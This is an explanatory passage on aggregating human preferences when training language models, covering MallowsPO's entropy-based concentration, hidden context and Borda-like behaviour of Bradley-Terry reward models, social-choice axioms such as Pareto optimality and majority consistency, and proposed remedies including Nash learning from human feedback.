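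Developers can make the scores more stable by weakening strong preferences. With Wu and colleagues' cautious loss and ρ = 0.05, raising the share who prefer A to B from 0.99 to 0.995 would move the probability of A over C only from 0.50 to 0.52. But the model could then no longer represent 99% agreement. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that keeping strong preferences may be worth the risk in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, while a general-purpose model may need the stability more.

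### Letting agreement vary between prompts

People probably agree more about the capital of Kentucky than about the best city to live in. Chen and colleagues' MallowsPO gives each prompt x its own concentration θ(x). In the version based on squared differences in position, the loss for a comparison that i wins is

log(1 + e^(−2θ(x)(s_i − s_j))),

with the scores defined as in DPO. If 2θ(x) = 1 for every prompt, this is the DPO loss. (A misprint in the paper gives the squared distance between ABC and CBA as 4 instead of 8, but the loss does not depend on that example.)

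A higher concentration gives a prompt more influence on training at first, but the same votes then produce a smaller final change in the language model. While the scores are still equal, doubling a prompt's concentration doubles its influence, so prompts on which people agree count for more. If many people judge each pair, the scores eventually settle where 2θ(x)(s_i − s_j) equals the logarithm of the observed odds. If 73% of people prefer A to B, that logarithm is about 1, so the scores end 0.5 apart when 2θ(x) = 2 and 2 apart when 2θ(x) = 0.5.

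If the Mallows assumptions and the values of θ(x) are correct, the scores of neighbouring answers always end 1 apart, so the trained model favours the better answer equally strongly whether 60% or 95% of people prefer it. A model trained with DPO would favour it much more strongly at 95%. With only one label per prompt, however, the scores never settle, and the effect on training speed probably matters more.

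A second version of MallowsPO uses the Kendall distance. It replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with the Mallows formula for the probability that two items appear in the same order as in the central ranking, and applies that formula to differences between scores instead of whole-number differences in rank.

Estimating θ(x) from votes would require several annotators for each prompt. Chen and colleagues instead use the language model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next words or word fragments. They average the entropy along the preferred and rejected answers and calculate

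−c log(average entropy / maximum possible entropy),

choosing c so that the average over the dataset is 1. They then use this value in place of 2θ(x). An entropy at 10% of the maximum gives a value 1.43 times as large as an entropy at 20%. Factual questions, such as the capital of Kentucky, received high values, and "How do you get over a fear?" received a low one.

The improvements over DPO were mostly modest. With GPT-4 as the judge, the squared-distance version beat DPO in 57.7% of comparisons on the dialogue data it was trained on when β was 0.1, but in only 50.7% when β was 0.5. On two other datasets, the win rates for both versions ranged from 53% to 61%. Chen and colleagues also added the entropy term to DPO and two of its variants, IPO and SimPO, and trained a larger model, Llama3-8B-Instruct. The table gives length-corrected win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with standard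 deviations of about 0.8 points.

| Method | Alone | With the entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| IPO | 43.4% | 44.7% |
| SimPO | 50.0% | 51.9% |

None of this shows that entropy measures human disagreement. A model can phrase advice about fear in many ways even if everyone would prefer the same advice, and it can give a confident answer to a question that divides people. Chen and colleagues checked the formula only on artificial rankings from a Mallows model. The Llama experiment had no human disagreement to measure, because a reward model chose the best and worst of five answers.

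The Kendall version also did better than DPO in a test with no prompts, where agreement could not vary from prompt to prompt, so at least part of its advantage must come from the different curve. Chen and colleagues leave open why the method works and how the entropy term contributes. One test would be to have ten or twenty people judge the same answers to a few hundred prompts and see whether entropy predicts how often they disagree.

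### One score for people who want different things

MallowsPO lets the amount of agreement vary but still gives each answer a single score, which is a problem if annotators disagree because they have different values. Siththaranjan and colleagues, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), call the unrecorded reasons behind people's preferences hidden context. They found that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, as Bradley-Terry fits do when annotators compare every pair equally often.

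Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers ABC because they value accuracy most, and 40% rank them BCA because they value kindness most. For every 100 annotators, A wins 120 pairwise comparisons, B wins 140 and C wins 40. The Bradley-Terry fit puts B first and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. Without C, A would have come first, so the order of A and B depends on which other answers the developers included.

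Whether this is a mistake depends on the aim. B is a reasonable compromise, because everybody ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. But the fitted scores do not show that people disagreed, and the developers never chose to settle the disagreement by Borda's rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that developers can see which answers people disagree about.

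### Voting axioms for reward models

Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, offers conditions that an aggregate should meet. One is Pareto optimality, which requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher score. Another is pairwise majority consistency, which requires that if the majority preferences form an order without cycles, the scores follow that order. The fitted order in the example above, BAC, violates pairwise majority consistency because the majority order is ABC.

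If every answer had its own score and everyone ranked every answer, a Bradley-Terry fit would always be Pareto optimal, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also wins more comparisons. This guarantee no longer holds when scores depend on features that answers share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) studies reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and assumes that each person's preferences have the same form. It shows that any rule that fits such a reward by minimising an ordinary convex loss, including the Bradley-Terry loss, can violate both conditions.

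Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that has only one voter. Suppose the answers have two features, detail and politeness, with the following values:

| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Voter's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

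The voter gives detail a weight of 0.5 and politeness a weight of 1, and so ranks the answers ACB. If the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the weights are about 0.998 for detail and 0.055 for politeness. These weights give the order ABC, although the only voter prefers C to B. Nearly all the weight goes to detail because two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the others mainly in detail.

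Without the limit on the weights, the fit could satisfy all three of one voter's comparisons and then increase the weights. When several voters disagree, however, large weights increase the loss on disputed comparisons, so the disagreement limits the weights in much the same way. The fit then uses its limited weights on common comparisons and on answers that differ greatly, and it can get a small difference wrong even when everyone agrees on it.

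A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can still violate both conditions, and that neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded weights can violate Pareto optimality. Their polynomial example needs more answers as the degree rises, from 4 for a linear reward to 112 for degree ten. A large network could therefore satisfy the conditions on a small dataset, but it also has to score a practically unlimited number of answers that nobody has compared. These worst-case results do not show how often real reward models fail.

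Large groups are also rarely unanimous, so Pareto optimality would seldom apply to thousands of human annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when developers judge answers by a short list of written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, and treat each principle as a voter. A violation would then mean giving the higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic. With human annotators, the majority condition usually matters more.

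Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Ge and colleagues build the ranking from the top in the order of Copeland's rule, and put an answer in the next place only if some weighted sum of features allows it. This satisfies both conditions, provided that each person's own ranking comes from such a sum.
- Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead of the rule. If the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the answers in each pair are equally far apart, a linear reward becomes Pareto optimal under some further assumptions. It can still contradict the majority.
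- Xiao and colleagues (2025) weight the loss by which answer the majority prefers. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that this satisfies both conditions, but only if the reward model can represent any ranking.

Nasipuri and colleagues also corrected an error in the proof by Ge and colleagues, whose result still holds. Their own method handles cases where the features make the desired order impossible. If answers A, B and C have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can produce only ABC or CBA. They therefore add a separate correction to each answer's score and keep the total correction as small as possible. The corrections do not carry over to new answers, so a second version also reduces the errors that the linear part makes on its own. On a dataset that records each annotator's labels, this linear part violated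 the conditions 16% less often than a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use scores. It aims for a way of answering that no alternative beats in more than half of comparisons. Social choice theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. For the cycle ABC, BCA and CAB, it would give each answer a third of the time. In the example with accuracy and kindness, it would always give A, because 60% of people prefer A to each alternative. The other 40% would always get the answer they like least.

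Serving both groups would require giving different answers to different people. Developers would then need to record who made each comparison and collect more than one comparison from each person.
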